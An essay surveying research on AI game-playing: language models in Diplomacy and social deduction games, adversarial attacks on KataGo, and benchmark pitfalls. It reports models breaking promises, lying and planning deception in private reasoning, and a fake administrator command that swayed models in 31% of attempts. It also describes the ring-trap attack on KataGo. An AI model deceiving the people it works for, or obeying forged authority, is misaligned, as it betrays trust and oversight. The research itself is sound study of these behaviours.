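Cicero was a specialised game system with a language model inside it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had general language models play the full game, including negotiation, without any training for it. The harness gave the models a text description of the board and a list of every legal move. In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better.

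The effect of conversation depended on the model. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the benchmark's scale when nobody could talk, but the two were about equal when players could negotiate. Other players continued to view o3 favourably even as its army grew. The researchers suggest that good relationships may have made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, honest diplomacy reduced its tactical advantage.

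To measure reliability, the researchers used one copy of GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and another to judge whether the next orders kept them. The table shows how often four models broke each kind of promise over eight games each.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
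| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models kept promises that were easy to keep and broke those that most limited their freedom. But a model can keep a promise of neutrality by accident if it does nothing, while a promise of support requires an order that names the right units and territories. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the main test, and the researchers mention invalid support orders as an early problem. Some of the broken promises may therefore have been failed attempts to help.

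Another experiment compared lies with other ways of persuading. The researchers set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey which tactic to use to win them over. Lies worked in 11% of attempts and a sincere apology also did fairly well, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little. A fake administrator's command to obey worked in 31%. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, a small model, so stronger models might be harder to fool. No people took part in any of these games.

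### Werewolf and Among Us

A Diplomacy player can succeed while lying very little, but social deduction games require some players to deceive because the rules give them a secret to protect. In Werewolf, the werewolves know each other and kill a villager each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect.

In Game Arena's version, models play on both sides. Kelly describes it as both a test of whether models can detect manipulation and a safe setting for studying their ability to deceive. In the ranking of 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was first and Gemini 3 Flash second. Kelly reports that both models noticed when a player's votes contradicted their public claims and used this to persuade teammates. That ranking predates the strongest models of late 2026.

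Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives each of seven models separate Werewolf ratings as wolf and as villager, because a single rating can hide a large difference in performance between the two roles. Each pair of models played only ten matches, so the ratings can reveal large differences between models but not small ones.

In the video game Among Us, players act as well as talk. Crew members carry out tasks around a map while impostors secretly kill them, and the players hold meetings to vote someone out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games between language models. The impostors mostly equivocated, giving vague or evasive answers, and seldom told outright lies. They equivocated more under pressure from other players.

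Equivocation rarely helped them win. A vague answer gives the other players little reason to suspect someone else, although it is hard to disprove. An impostor who falsely claims to have seen another player near the body risks exposure but may turn several votes against that player.

Impostors can also deceive by standing at a task and pretending to do it. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a version of Among Us built in Minecraft to study this. The models see images of a three-dimensional world, move around in it and talk during meetings, so researchers can compare a model's misleading actions with what it says.

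### Blood on the Clocktower

A false story is much harder to maintain in Blood on the Clocktower than in Werewolf. In both games, a secret evil team kills at night and everyone votes on an execution by day. In Blood on the Clocktower, the evil team wins if its leader, the Demon, survives long enough. Each player also has a role with a special power, and many of the good roles provide information about other players. A liar's claims have to fit this information, although some of it may be false.

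In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a benchmark based on 386 games between language models. In each game, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the best player. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it should win about 92% of games between the two.

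In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. Harper's evil teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power had already taken effect. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

Harper made the accusation, and the good team executed Alex. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of executed players, then confirmed that Alex had been the Baron. The good players concluded that Harper was a real Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

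Harper lied about being the Investigator, but the accusation was true and misled the other players more than the lie did. The sacrifice was a bluff by action that made Harper look like an enemy of the evil team. The Undertaker's honest report then supported the false story, so no further lie was needed. Alex had anticipated that report, which makes this a better example of planned deception than anything in Cicero's games.

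A short calculation shows why the good team believed Harper. Suppose they thought Harper equally likely to be a real or a fake Investigator. Suppose also that a real one accuses an evil player 80% of the time and a fake one does so with probability *s*. Once the accusation proves correct, the chance that Harper is real is

0.8 / (0.8 + *s*)

This probability is 94% if fake Investigators accuse a teammate 5% of the time, 80% if they do so 20% of the time, and 50% if they do it as often as real ones. Like bluffing in poker, the trick depends on being rare. The good team was wrong to treat a correct accusation as near proof, because an evil team with an expendable member could easily sacrifice that member to make one.

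In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player had the power to take over the role if the Demon died. That player noted in private reasoning that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". She joined the calls to execute the Demon and proposed executing the Saint next if the game continued. The Saint is a good player whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. The Saint agreed, convinced that executing the Demon would end the game.

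This private reasoning is relevant to the dispute about intention. Cicero's plans consisted only of moves, while here the model wrote down what the others would fail to realise and how it could benefit. Park and colleagues point out that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. But here it matches what the model then did, which is reasonable evidence of intention on a functionalist view.

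Patel also says the games show that current models are still limited at strategy and reasoning over a long game. The best schemes are selected examples, so they don't show how often such plans work. Teammates were also copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to anticipate each other. An evil team of different models would be a harder test of whether teammates can keep a shared story consistent.

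### Are models better at lying than at detecting lies?

If Astra wins 92% of its games against Opus 4.6 and plays each side equally often, it must win at least 84% on each side. But a high win rate on the evil side could mean that Astra lies well or that Opus 4.6 is easy to fool. To separate the two, one can give each model a rating *L* for playing evil and a rating *D* for playing good. The chance that an evil team of model *A* beats a good team of model *B* is then

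1 / (1 + 10^(−(*L_A* − *D_B* + *c*)/400))

where *c* measures how much the rules favour the evil side. With enough games, these ratings can show which models are better at playing evil and which are better at playing good. They can't show whether a model lies better than it detects lies. Adding 100 points to every *L* and subtracting 100 from *c* would leave every prediction unchanged, so the comparison between *L* and *D* depends on an arbitrary choice.

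Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports that the advantage of OpenAI's models in Patel's benchmark comes from playing on the good side, where they are more sceptical of a single piece of evidence. Blanco also reports that Anthropic's models are nearly as good as OpenAI's at playing evil. The difference in scepticism fits the fake Investigator game, in which a team of Claude models trusted Harper because of one confirmed accusation.

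Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, lists 25 models' win rates on each side. Its matches consist of mirrored eight-player games in which the two models swap sides. The table shows some of its results from spring 2026.

| Model | Matches | Win rate as good | Win rate as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 34 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | 88% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 82 | 76% | 63% |
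| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 68% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30 | 13% | 37% |
| All models | | 60% | 40% |

Good teams won 60% of all 1,322 games, but the rules may favour the good side, so this doesn't show that models detect lies better than they tell them. Comparing models is more informative. DeepSeek V3.2 was only slightly below average as evil but won almost no games as good, so it probably struggled to work out whom to believe. MiMo seems relatively stronger as good and Kimi as evil, but with about 30 games per side, each win rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

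Human players could provide the missing standard, but none of these Clocktower games included people. If people played both sides against the same models, researchers could see whether a model was further ahead of them at lying or at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) takes a less direct approach with Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. It gives cleaned game transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo, which tries to identify the two mafia members. If GPT-4-Turbo is right less often in games between language models than in games between people, the models presumably hide their roles better than people do.

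This method counts everything a mafia member says as a lie, including true remarks about how someone voted. The judge is also a language model, so it may miss signs that a person would notice, or notice signs that a person would miss. The Diplomacy games suggest that human judges would not necessarily be better, since human players there caught only five of the 45 lies that other humans told them.

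## Opponents who search for weaknesses

Most of the scores so far were measured against opponents who were only trying to win the next game. A more patient opponent can study a program for a mistake it makes every time, then try to provoke it. Average strength is a player's win rate against ordinary opponents, while robustness is how well the player does against someone looking for a flaw, and a program can be extremely strong without being robust.

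Suppose two programs play in a league where one opponent in a hundred knows a certain trap. Program A falls for it every time. Program B is weaker in normal games but avoids the trap.

| Opponent | Share of games | Program A wins | Program B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Player who sets the trap | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Whole league | 100% | 98% | 90% |

By the Elo formula, A is about 680 points above its average opponent and B about 380. But A is fully exploitable, because anyone who knows the trap beats it every time. A therefore keeps its high rating only while few people know the trap. If a share *t* of opponents set it, A wins 0.99(1 − *t*) of its games, which drops below B's 90% once *t* passes about 9%.

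### What self-play leaves out

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. But real programs play a limited number of games, and training corrects the network only on positions that come up in those games. Some positions arise only after one side has deliberately played badly for a hundred moves, so two copies of a strong program almost never reach them. The network still assigns these positions values based on what it learned from others, but training has never checked those values against a result.

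In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards familiar positions. An "expert" finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. Programs like AlphaZero train to be champions, but an opponent may steer the game towards positions unfamiliar to them.

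### The trap that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They built an adversary, a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its internal parameters. They started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

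The adversary first found a flaw in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while stray enemy stones still stood in its territory, so it got no points for that territory under the computer rules it used. The adversary won 99.9% of these games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

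Because this could be dismissed as a technicality of the rules, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained another, which found a flaw in how KataGo evaluates board positions.

The new trap works like this:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, meaning that KataGo should be able to capture it whenever it likes.
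2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. Once the ring has no way out, the adversary fills the last empty points next to it and captures the whole ring.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74, then took more than a hundred moves to complete it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

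The ring itself seems to cause the error. When the researchers broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone, the real position hardly changed, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that its network evaluates whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails on large rings. Such rings are rare in normal games, so the fault would seldom have hurt KataGo's results in training.

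More search helps KataGo, but not enough.

| KataGo's search cycles per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 search cycles per move. Ten million cycles take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. They also let KataGo search for a billion cycles in five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

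The adversary plays Go very poorly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server, it settled at a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games. Beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a circle that no list of Elo ratings can represent.

Another of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trap by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. In another game, Pelrine gave the program nine free stones and still won. With that head start, a human professional should beat any opponent virtually every time. Other people have since used the trap against four more Go programs, so it is a general strategy rather than a lucky sequence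 against one network.

### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved network, the adversary won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 search cycles per move.

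*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The other used a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, so the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives results when the defended program used 65,536 search cycles per move.

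| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training games that start from trap positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used rings, which differed in size and shape in ways a person would find unimportant. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to attacks it had trained against, but an attacker using a slightly different ring could still beat it. The defender had apparently learned to recognise particular attacks without learning what makes a ring unsafe.

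One attacker found a different flaw in a KataGo network from December 2023. It set up positions where KataGo gave away two stones, apparently because KataGo predicted that it could capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would have repeated an earlier position. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search cycles, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

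The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 cycles but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training defenders to stop known ones. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

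It is unclear whether KataGo's 2026 networks would withstand a new attack. The newest network in the study dates from May 2024, and the developers may have covered many more kinds of ring since then. But every earlier round ended with a new attacker that could win, so the burden of proof seems to be on anyone who says the problem is solved.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one Dota 2 program. To find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five, the company let anyone play against it online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games, according to Berner and colleagues. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, usually because they were losing. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

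GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. In all, 29 teams beat the system at least once. One team took ten of the 42 human wins, and only three other teams won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

The ten wins came in one streak. Even a team with a 70% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so this team had probably found a method. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the method. The players avoided group fights and spread out to attack along separate lanes. They killed OpenAI Five's computer-controlled soldiers before these could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are near. They used invisibility,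 which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient, the structure whose loss ends the game.

This is close to what JerAx of OG said his team would have done against stronger humans. At least one team managed to split up under similar restrictions, which answers the objection that the heroes allowed against OpenAI Five were not mobile enough for that.

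OpenAI had switched off the system's learning, which gave the players an advantage over normal opponents because they all faced the same fixed version. WIN.gg notes that teams repeated whatever had worked. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind found in hand-written programs. That seems fair, as most of the players who won were very highly ranked.

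But four days of play by the public is a weak test. As far as Wang and colleagues know, Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo for about three years without exploiting the ring trap before a program trained to beat KataGo found it. The Arena players had no copy of OpenAI Five to train against, so the event shows that its weaknesses were hard for people to find quickly, but gives little evidence of how many there were.

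### AlphaStar's untested weaknesses

AlphaStar's best-known weakness appeared in its live game against MaNa, when it never found a way to stop his repeated transport raids. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls this a "blatant failure" to manage its units sensibly.

MaNa and TLO had less chance to use what they noticed in their earlier matches, because DeepMind brought a different agent to each game. The Escapist reports that the human player often spotted a weakness but could not face the same agent again. In the later online test, according to Scientific American, some players noticed after 50 games that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

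Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, reported a rough consensus that the later version won through very good unit control despite clear gaps in its knowledge of the game. If so, opponents with time to prepare might have done much better. AlphaStar's league included exploiters trained to find such gaps, but they could find only what their training led them to try, and people could not study a fixed agent in either public test.

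### A rule that self-play misses

Go and StarCraft are too complicated for anyone to list a program's mistakes, but in Nim the right move is known for every position. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning rule depends on parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. Write each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise there is a move that makes every count even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the columns look like this:

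| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the middle count is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which makes all the counts even. The opponent's next move will always make at least one count odd again. A child who can write numbers in binary can learn this method.

In a 2026 study in *Machine Learning*, Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They then checked how often its value network correctly identified who was winning.

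| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did no better than chance, and its choice of moves was nearly random. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own past versions had risen for most of the training, so anyone who looked only at the rating would have concluded that it was learning the game.

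It also missed winning moves in the smallest version. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and the search did not find the right move in four million cycles.

Zhou and Riis blame the neural network more than self-play. When they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for every position, the five-heap program chose the right move about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need to compute parity, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. These are good controls, but the table experiment covers only five heaps, where self-play can visit most positions, so it doesn't show that exploration would be adequate in a larger game.

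The choice of input also matters. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a page about related work by Riis, shows that a network given the previous position as well can learn a simple rule for restoring the balance. Other designs might do better, and Zhou and Riis don't claim to prove that the AlphaZero method can never master Nim.

One reason to expect less trouble in chess and Go is that most of a Go board is usually enough for a decent guess about who is winning, whereas a Nim position with one heap hidden gives no information about it. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates Nim, and the network of the chess engine Leela gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but Leela's search corrected the mistake almost at once. The Nim result therefore doesn't imply that chess and Go programs are weaker than they appear, but it does show that a program can keep improving against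 itself without learning the principle of the game. KataGo's trouble with rings looks like another case of this.

### What separates the cases

Some systems have held up well against opponents who could study them. Ataraxos lost only one of its 20 games against Niemeijer, although he knew its strategy was fixed. Its training, like DeepNash's, aims at an equilibrium. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both call DeepNash's approach a promising alternative to ordinary self-play.

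Hidden information may help too. A Stratego program that always hides its Flag in the same place will lose to any opponent that learns the habit, including later versions of itself. Training therefore continually discourages predictable play in Stratego, but not in Go.

But the training method can't be the whole explanation. The Generals.io agent learned by plain self-play, yet it won about three quarters of its games against Mithraaaa, who played it often enough to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos relies on neural networks trained on its own games, so it too may misjudge positions those games never reached.

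The systems also faced very different searches for weaknesses. The adversary that found the ring trap trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and could query KataGo's network at any time. Niemeijer played 20 games and relied on his own judgment. KataGo already had the flaw in 2021, but it would almost certainly have passed a test like his.

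Ataraxos may well be more robust than KataGo, but its match can't establish that. A fair comparison would require training an adversary against a frozen copy of Ataraxos, with the same access Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. Ataraxos was cheap to train, so such an attack should be affordable.

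## What a language model's game score measures

A game score doesn't show why a language model won. The model may have reasoned well about the position, but it may also have been trained on a lot of text about the game, faced opponents that kept making illegal moves, or received help that the rules don't allow.

A player observes what has happened, forms a belief about what is hidden, and chooses an action that fits the belief. A model that loses may have failed at any of these steps, and its win rate doesn't show which.

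### From observation to belief

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests the steps separately in three games. In the first and simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the model has to work out how often the opponent plays each. The second is a small version of poker in which three players hold one card each. In the third, The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide not knowing it. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

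The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, both from 2025. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could record their internal activations just before each choice. They trained a linear formula to predict the hidden fact from those activations, then tested it on games not used in training. They also asked the models directly what the hidden fact was.

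The internal readings were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word test, where the researchers could not train the formula in the usual way.

To check whether the inference came from the formula rather than from Llama, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the information in the prompt instead of the activations. The new formula was nearly as good at estimating how often the opponent played A, which takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, so Llama must have done some of that inference itself.

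When the prompt described two types of opponent by how often they played A, the larger models' beliefs about which type they faced, as read from their internal states, were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds.

The models also reacted less and less to new evidence. Suppose type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of type 2 by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B should divide them by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95. In the early rounds, Llama's internal belief shifted by roughly the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct shifts was less than half its initial value, and the shifts were too small. An opponent might exploit this by cooperating early and then changing its behaviour.

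### From belief to action

Suppose choosing A pays 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while choosing B pays 3 and 5. If the opponent plays A with probability *q*, the two choices are worth

A: 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*

B: 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q*

so A is better whenever *q* is above one half. A player who believes that *q* is 0.7 and still chooses B gives up 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2 points.

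The three models often lost points this way. They would have scored higher in about 95% of the two-action games by acting on their own internal beliefs. That percentage counts even tiny gains, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's score was 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play. Choosing the best action given its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, bringing it to about 97.5%.

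Part of the cause is Llama's trivial bias toward the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the right choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was right. The bias stayed with the letter even when the prompt listed B first. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably raise the models' scores.

The models may not use such beliefs to choose their actions at all. In the hardest version of the opponent test, they had to work out each type's likely strategy from its payoffs. The internal readings were least accurate there, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, perhaps by reacting directly to the opponent's past moves. An inaccurate belief therefore doesn't prove that a model plays badly. The finding about lost points still holds, because it requires only that the model contained the information when it chose and didn't make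 full use of it.

The models also had to reply with only the chosen action, so they couldn't reason in writing. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that don't require access to a model's internals, using GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, from early 2026. GPT-5 and Claude, which could reason in writing first, stated much more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias. Their updating still got worse over time, but more slowly than in the older models.

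GPT-5.4 mini, answering without written reasoning, would have done better by acting on its stated belief in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. Newer models have therefore nearly closed the gap between belief and action in the simplest games. It is still unclear how much of the gap remains in more complex games when models reason first.

### Games that nobody has played before

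Language models have read a lot about chess and poker, so a good result in those games may partly reflect memory. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new games, for which no strategy guides exist. Its software assembles two-player card games from parts such as betting rounds, auctions and card swaps. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opposing card at a 50% risk of losing a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks earns a bonus and each king loses points.

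Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of 50 such games. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Matches played in 2026 | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
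| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April–May | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The difference between two players' strengths is the expected margin, which is one player's gain minus the other's. GPT-6 Astra's strength is 3.28 higher than that of Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. Astra should therefore win about 1.6 chips per game from Llama, which is half the margin because Llama loses the same number. The September models are not clearly ahead of the best spring models.

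The ranking carried over to games outside the benchmark. On ten new games from the same generator, the predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for ten generated games without betting and 0.95 for six other games combined, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Games resembling the small poker variants common in research reproduced the ranking no better than the others.

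This is good evidence that the scores don't come from remembered solutions. A model can still apply general ideas from poker to new rules, and Shadarevian and colleagues say they want to measure this kind of carry-over. A high rank correlation is easier to get when the field includes models as weak as Llama 3.3. The ranking still predicted results on the six other games after the researchers allowed for each model's place on a general chatbot leaderboard, but the interval for that correlation runs from 0.34 to 1.

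The researchers could compute equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games. Five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra lost no value on at least 99% of its decisions against equilibrium play.

A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be exploitable. In the earlier poker example, a player who bets every hand does as well against an equilibrium opponent as one who bluffs at the right rate, but earns less once an opponent notices the habit. The models seldom randomised as equilibrium play does, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this predictability in the top models. But their estimate assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium, so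 the full exploitability could be higher.

Another experiment separates knowing an opponent's strategy from acting on that knowledge. Models played against programs with fixed strategies, and in some matches they received a full description of the program's strategy. In five solved games, the researchers scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
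|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores just above 1 are sampling error. Given a description of what the opponent will do, the two newer models choose almost perfectly, unlike the 2024 and 2025 models in the two-action games. Without the description they lose some of that advantage. This is hardly a failure of reasoning, because each match lasted a single deal and the models kept no memory of earlier ones, so they could not have learned much about the opponent.

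### Finding an opponent's rule

A longer contest gives a player more to learn from, provided it looks for the right pattern. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent might always copy the player's last move. If the player rotates through rock, paper and scissors, the opponent will also play each a third of the time. A player that only counts moves will think the opponent is using the unexploitable strategy. But once a player spots the rule, it can win every round by playing the move that beats its own last one, such as paper after rock.

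Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure*, gave models records of 100 to 1,000 rounds and asked which strategies from a list the players were using. They tested five models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B) and one from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which they tested with and without its reasoning mode. In all seven set-ups, the models identified players who followed a rule, such as copying, less often than players who chose at random with fixed probabilities. The difference was statistically clear for all except GPT-5.

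Longer records did not help and often made the answers worse. The records contained enough evidence to identify the strategy, since a simple program that picked the listed strategy most likely to produce the record was right every time. A language model that can write and run code could probably do the same, so a harness with tools might change this result completely.

The researchers also had models continue the games as the players would. In 42% of the 282 cases where a model misidentified a player's strategy, the overall frequencies of its moves were still within two percentage points of the true ones. A test that compared only frequencies would have passed the model in those cases.

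When Wang and colleagues supplied the true history at every step and asked only for the next move, DeepSeek's reasoning mode was right 93% of the time and GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. Recent models can evidently apply such a rule one move at a time. But the study included none of the strongest models of 2026, so it can't show whether those models also recover rules reliably from long records.

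### Illegal moves and added memory

The harness can matter as much as any of this. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition held for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The agents played a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the troop-allocation game Colonel Blotto, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf. The table covers the final stage.

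| Game | What happens after an illegal move | Games with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software plays "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the game ends | 8.5% |
| Codenames | The game ends at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | A retry or a silent correction, and in some cases a forfeit | 50.3% |

The zero in the first row is partly a result of how the software handles invalid answers. If an agent writes nonsense in the prisoner's dilemma, the software records it as having cooperated, and a researcher might mistake it for a trusting player.

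Forfeits can also make an average player look good. Suppose an agent never breaks the rules, its opponents forfeit half of its games, and it wins half of the rest. It wins 75% overall, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 190 points, although it plays no better than its opponents. In Secret Mafia, which came close to this, the top-ranked small agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129 and forfeited 61. Games that ended early lasted less than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12, so they contained hardly any deception to measure.

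*MINDGAMES* proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a ranking measures who survives other players' mistakes if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical game with errors ends less than halfway through its normal length. This seems a sensible check for any contest between language models.

Some of the errors came from losing track of the game, such as trying to protect a player who had already been eliminated. Adding a memory doesn't necessarily help. When one team gave a small model a module for remembering and deducing, its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. With the same module, the model won 45% of its games after the team trained it on games played by a stronger model. Another team's specially trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, finished ahead of a much larger GPT-5 that had only a prompt.

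Illegal moves were rare in the 2026 card games, where the harness listed the legal actions on every turn and had to replace at most 0.33% of any model's moves. That list removes most opportunities for error, so comparing the two competitions can't show how much the models themselves have improved, though newer models probably follow rules better.

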